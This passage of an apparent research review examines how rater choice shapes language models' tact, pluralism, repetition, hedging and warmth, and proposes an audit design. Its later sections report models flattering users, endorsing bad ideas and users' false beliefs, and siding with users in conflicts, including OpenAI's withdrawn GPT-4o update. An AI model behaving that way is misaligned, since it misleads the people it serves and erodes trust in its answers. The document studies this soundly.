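Even perfect agreement with two experts would not show whose norms GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect. GPT-4o-mini might score emotional awareness by liberal participants' standards, in which case the model trained on their ratings would score higher even if conservatives preferred the other model's replies. Ali and colleagues could test this by asking new liberal and conservative raters to compare the two models.

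*PLURAL* (Agarwal, 2026) trained models to reflect national values recorded in a survey, then asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge replies without knowing which model had written them. These raters considered the trained models' replies more representative of their national values. However, a reply can represent a country's values by repeating a stereotype, and it can express those values tactlessly.

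### Whether released models match people's preferences

Researchers who study released models usually compare the models' behaviour with people's preferences, without access to the training data. They can find a mismatch this way, but they can't tell whether the choice of raters caused it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had selected three replies to represent different values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. For a request about redecorating a living room, one reply emphasised personal style, another practicality and durability, and a third was balanced.

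Most of the requests contrasted either secular with traditional values or self-expression with "survival", meaning economic and physical security. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o classified the answers. People in every country varied widely, but the models' English answers almost always favored secular values and self-expression. The models' scores matched those of only 41% of people.

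The other 59% may not have wanted something very different. Each person saw only about seven requests for each contrast, so someone with no consistent preference could easily land on one side by chance. If nobody had a preference, about a quarter of people would still match the models on both contrasts. The models' uniformity is stronger evidence of a mismatch. In 60–80% of cases, none of a model's four replies were on the traditional side, and the same was true of the survival side.

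The models' uniformity could come from the documents they first learned from, their raters, their developers' written rules, or training on other models' replies. The study doesn't separate these causes, so it only suggests a link to the choice of raters.

The choice of candidate replies affects which preferences a model can learn. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people want a reply that supports their faith and others want a secular one. If every candidate is secular, raters can't express a preference for a religious one. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO and three other methods failed to learn common preferences from ordinary sets of candidates. The methods did much better when the researchers deliberately prompted a model to write replies that reflected different values. One model prompted this way provided more useful candidates than ordinary sampling from 21 models.

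Recruiting a wider range of raters may therefore achieve little unless the replies they compare vary too. If every reply in the promotion example were a version of W, the four raters who want some advice could only choose between kinds of comfort. Their choices might look like noise, even though they would clearly prefer M if they saw it.

### Repeating the same kind of support

A reply that seems tactful once can become irritating when a model follows the same formula throughout a conversation. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) identified ten tactics in supportive messages, such as validating feelings, asking questions and giving advice, and measured how often a tactic in one message appeared again in the same supporter's next message. The rate was 0.27 for people and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which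 are all old models now.

The conversations were not closely matched. The people were comforting a partner with trouble at work, while the models were answering users with various problems. Some of those users may have kept asking for advice, in which case repeating it would be appropriate.

Longer messages also repeat more tactics by chance. If each message contains five of the ten tactics, chosen at random, half of the tactics in one message will, on average, appear in the next. The table below applies this calculation to a second experiment, in which Zhan and colleagues trained two small Qwen models. The reward came from a model trained on more than 36,000 preference pairs based on counselling theory, and some versions were also rewarded for changing tactics.

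| Writer | Words per message | Tactics per message | Repetition expected by chance | Actual repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Smaller model, untrained | 70 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Smaller model, counselling reward | 199 | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Smaller model, both rewards | 171 | 5.04 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Larger model, untrained | 75 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Larger model, counselling reward | 205 | 6.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
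| Larger model, both rewards | 170 | 4.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The counselling reward raised repetition in both models by about as much as we would expect from messages that contain more tactics. But length may not explain all the repetition in the released models. Zhan and colleagues report that these models were much more likely to use a tactic if they had just used it, while a person's previous message made little difference.

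This experiment shows that a reward based on preferences can change a model's manner by making its replies longer and fuller. It doesn't compare different raters, so it can't show that the released models repeat themselves because of who rated them. Another language model scored the trained models' empathy, and each reply followed earlier messages written by a person instead of by the model. The results may differ in a real conversation.

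Repetition may matter to users. In conversations with the released models, users tended to be less willing to talk to the model again when it repeated itself more, but the correlation was weak (−0.29). They may also have had other reasons, such as the repeated answer being unhelpful.

### Hedging and indirectness

Zhao and Hawkins suggest that models hedge more than people because developers trained them to put avoiding harm ahead of building rapport. Their comparison of freely written feedback can't test this, because all three models had already been through such training.

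A multiple-choice experiment in the same paper offers a limited test. In each scenario, someone asks for an opinion on a performance, and the model chooses among eight answers such as "It wasn't terrible". Zhao and Hawkins compared the answers a model gave by default with those it gave when its goal was to make the person feel good. If later training makes models kinder by default, the two sets of answers should become more alike.

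| Model | Correlation before later training | Correlation after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The answers became less alike in all four models except the smallest, which often failed to do the task. This result counts slightly against the explanation, but eight fixed sentences are a poor guide to how a model hedges when it writes freely. The later training also included more than raters' preferences.

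People's choices between the freely written replies don't clearly support the explanation either. They usually preferred the models' feedback, but preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in their mix of politeness strategies. Training on these choices might therefore have done little to make a model hedge. By contrast, in the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, preferred replies contained more indirect language. Raters' preference for hedging may depend on whether they are reading personal advice or comments on a performance.

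### Warmth and agreement

Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests before the release had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

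This is unusually direct evidence about a released model, because OpenAI itself linked the change in the model's manner to a change in whose ratings counted. But OpenAI had made several changes at once and did not publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the users' ratings.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how eleven models respond when users describe conflicts with other people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, people who received agreeable replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated those replies as better. Training on recipients' ratings could therefore reward a model for taking their side. The study doesn't show that such ratings caused the eleven models' behaviour, since the researchers did not train any of them.

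Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models on replies rewritten to sound warmer. On tasks with known answers, the warm models made more errors than the originals and more often endorsed users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. The experiment shows that training for warmth can reduce accuracy. It only suggests that choosing raters who like warmth would do the same, because the models learned from rewritten replies rather than raters' choices.

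### An audit of tact

A developer could test the effect of rater choice more directly by combining the strengths of these studies:

1. Before training, set aside messages on which careful raters disagree. The dataset that Zhang and colleagues released has more than 2,500 items with at least ten raters each, which provides a place to look. Repeating some items with the replies in reverse order helps to exclude careless disagreement.
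2. Train versions of the model that differ only in the raters or in how the ratings are combined. Use the same messages and the same number of comparisons, and repeat each training run. Include versions trained on random groups of raters, to show how large a difference chance can produce.
3. Have each version write several replies to every test message, and include some long conversations.
4. Recruit a fresh panel of people whose ratings were not used in training. They should compare the replies without knowing which version wrote them, and should also say whether each reply is acceptable. Some should be recipients responding to messages about their own lives.
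5. Report preference rates separately for each group. Group people by their answers to other items as well as by characteristics such as age and country.
6. If language models also judge the replies, use at least two from different developers and compare both with the panel on the contested messages.
7. Check the replies for false claims and unjustified agreement, which recipients may not notice.

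In the promotion example, training on majority votes would rank W first, while training on pooled comparisons would rank M first. Suppose the developers train one model each way. Model A mostly writes comforting replies like W, and model B mostly writes mixed replies like M. A fresh panel of 1,000 people might give these invented results:

| Panel members | Prefer A to B | Find A acceptable | Find B acceptable |
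|---|---|---|---|
| 600 who usually choose comfort | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 400 who usually choose some advice | 10% | 30% | 95% |
| Everyone | 58% | 69% | 92% |

A developer who looked only at the overall preference rate would choose A. The separate rates show that the second group strongly prefers B, and the acceptability ratings show that most of this group finds A's replies unacceptable. Few people in either group object to B.

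Detecting small differences requires a much larger panel. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups' preference rates, the developers would need about 1,600 independent judgements from each group, compared with about 100 from each for a 20-point difference. Fifty judgements from one person don't count as fifty independent ones, for the same reason as in POPQUORN.

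Language models can judge many more replies cheaply, but more judgements don't correct a bias. One model might choose A in 80% of comparisons because its instructions reward validation, while another chooses A in 40%. Their average would be 60%, close to the panel's 58%, even though neither model represents either group well. The developers should therefore compare each model's judgements with each group's on individual messages before using it to extend the audit.
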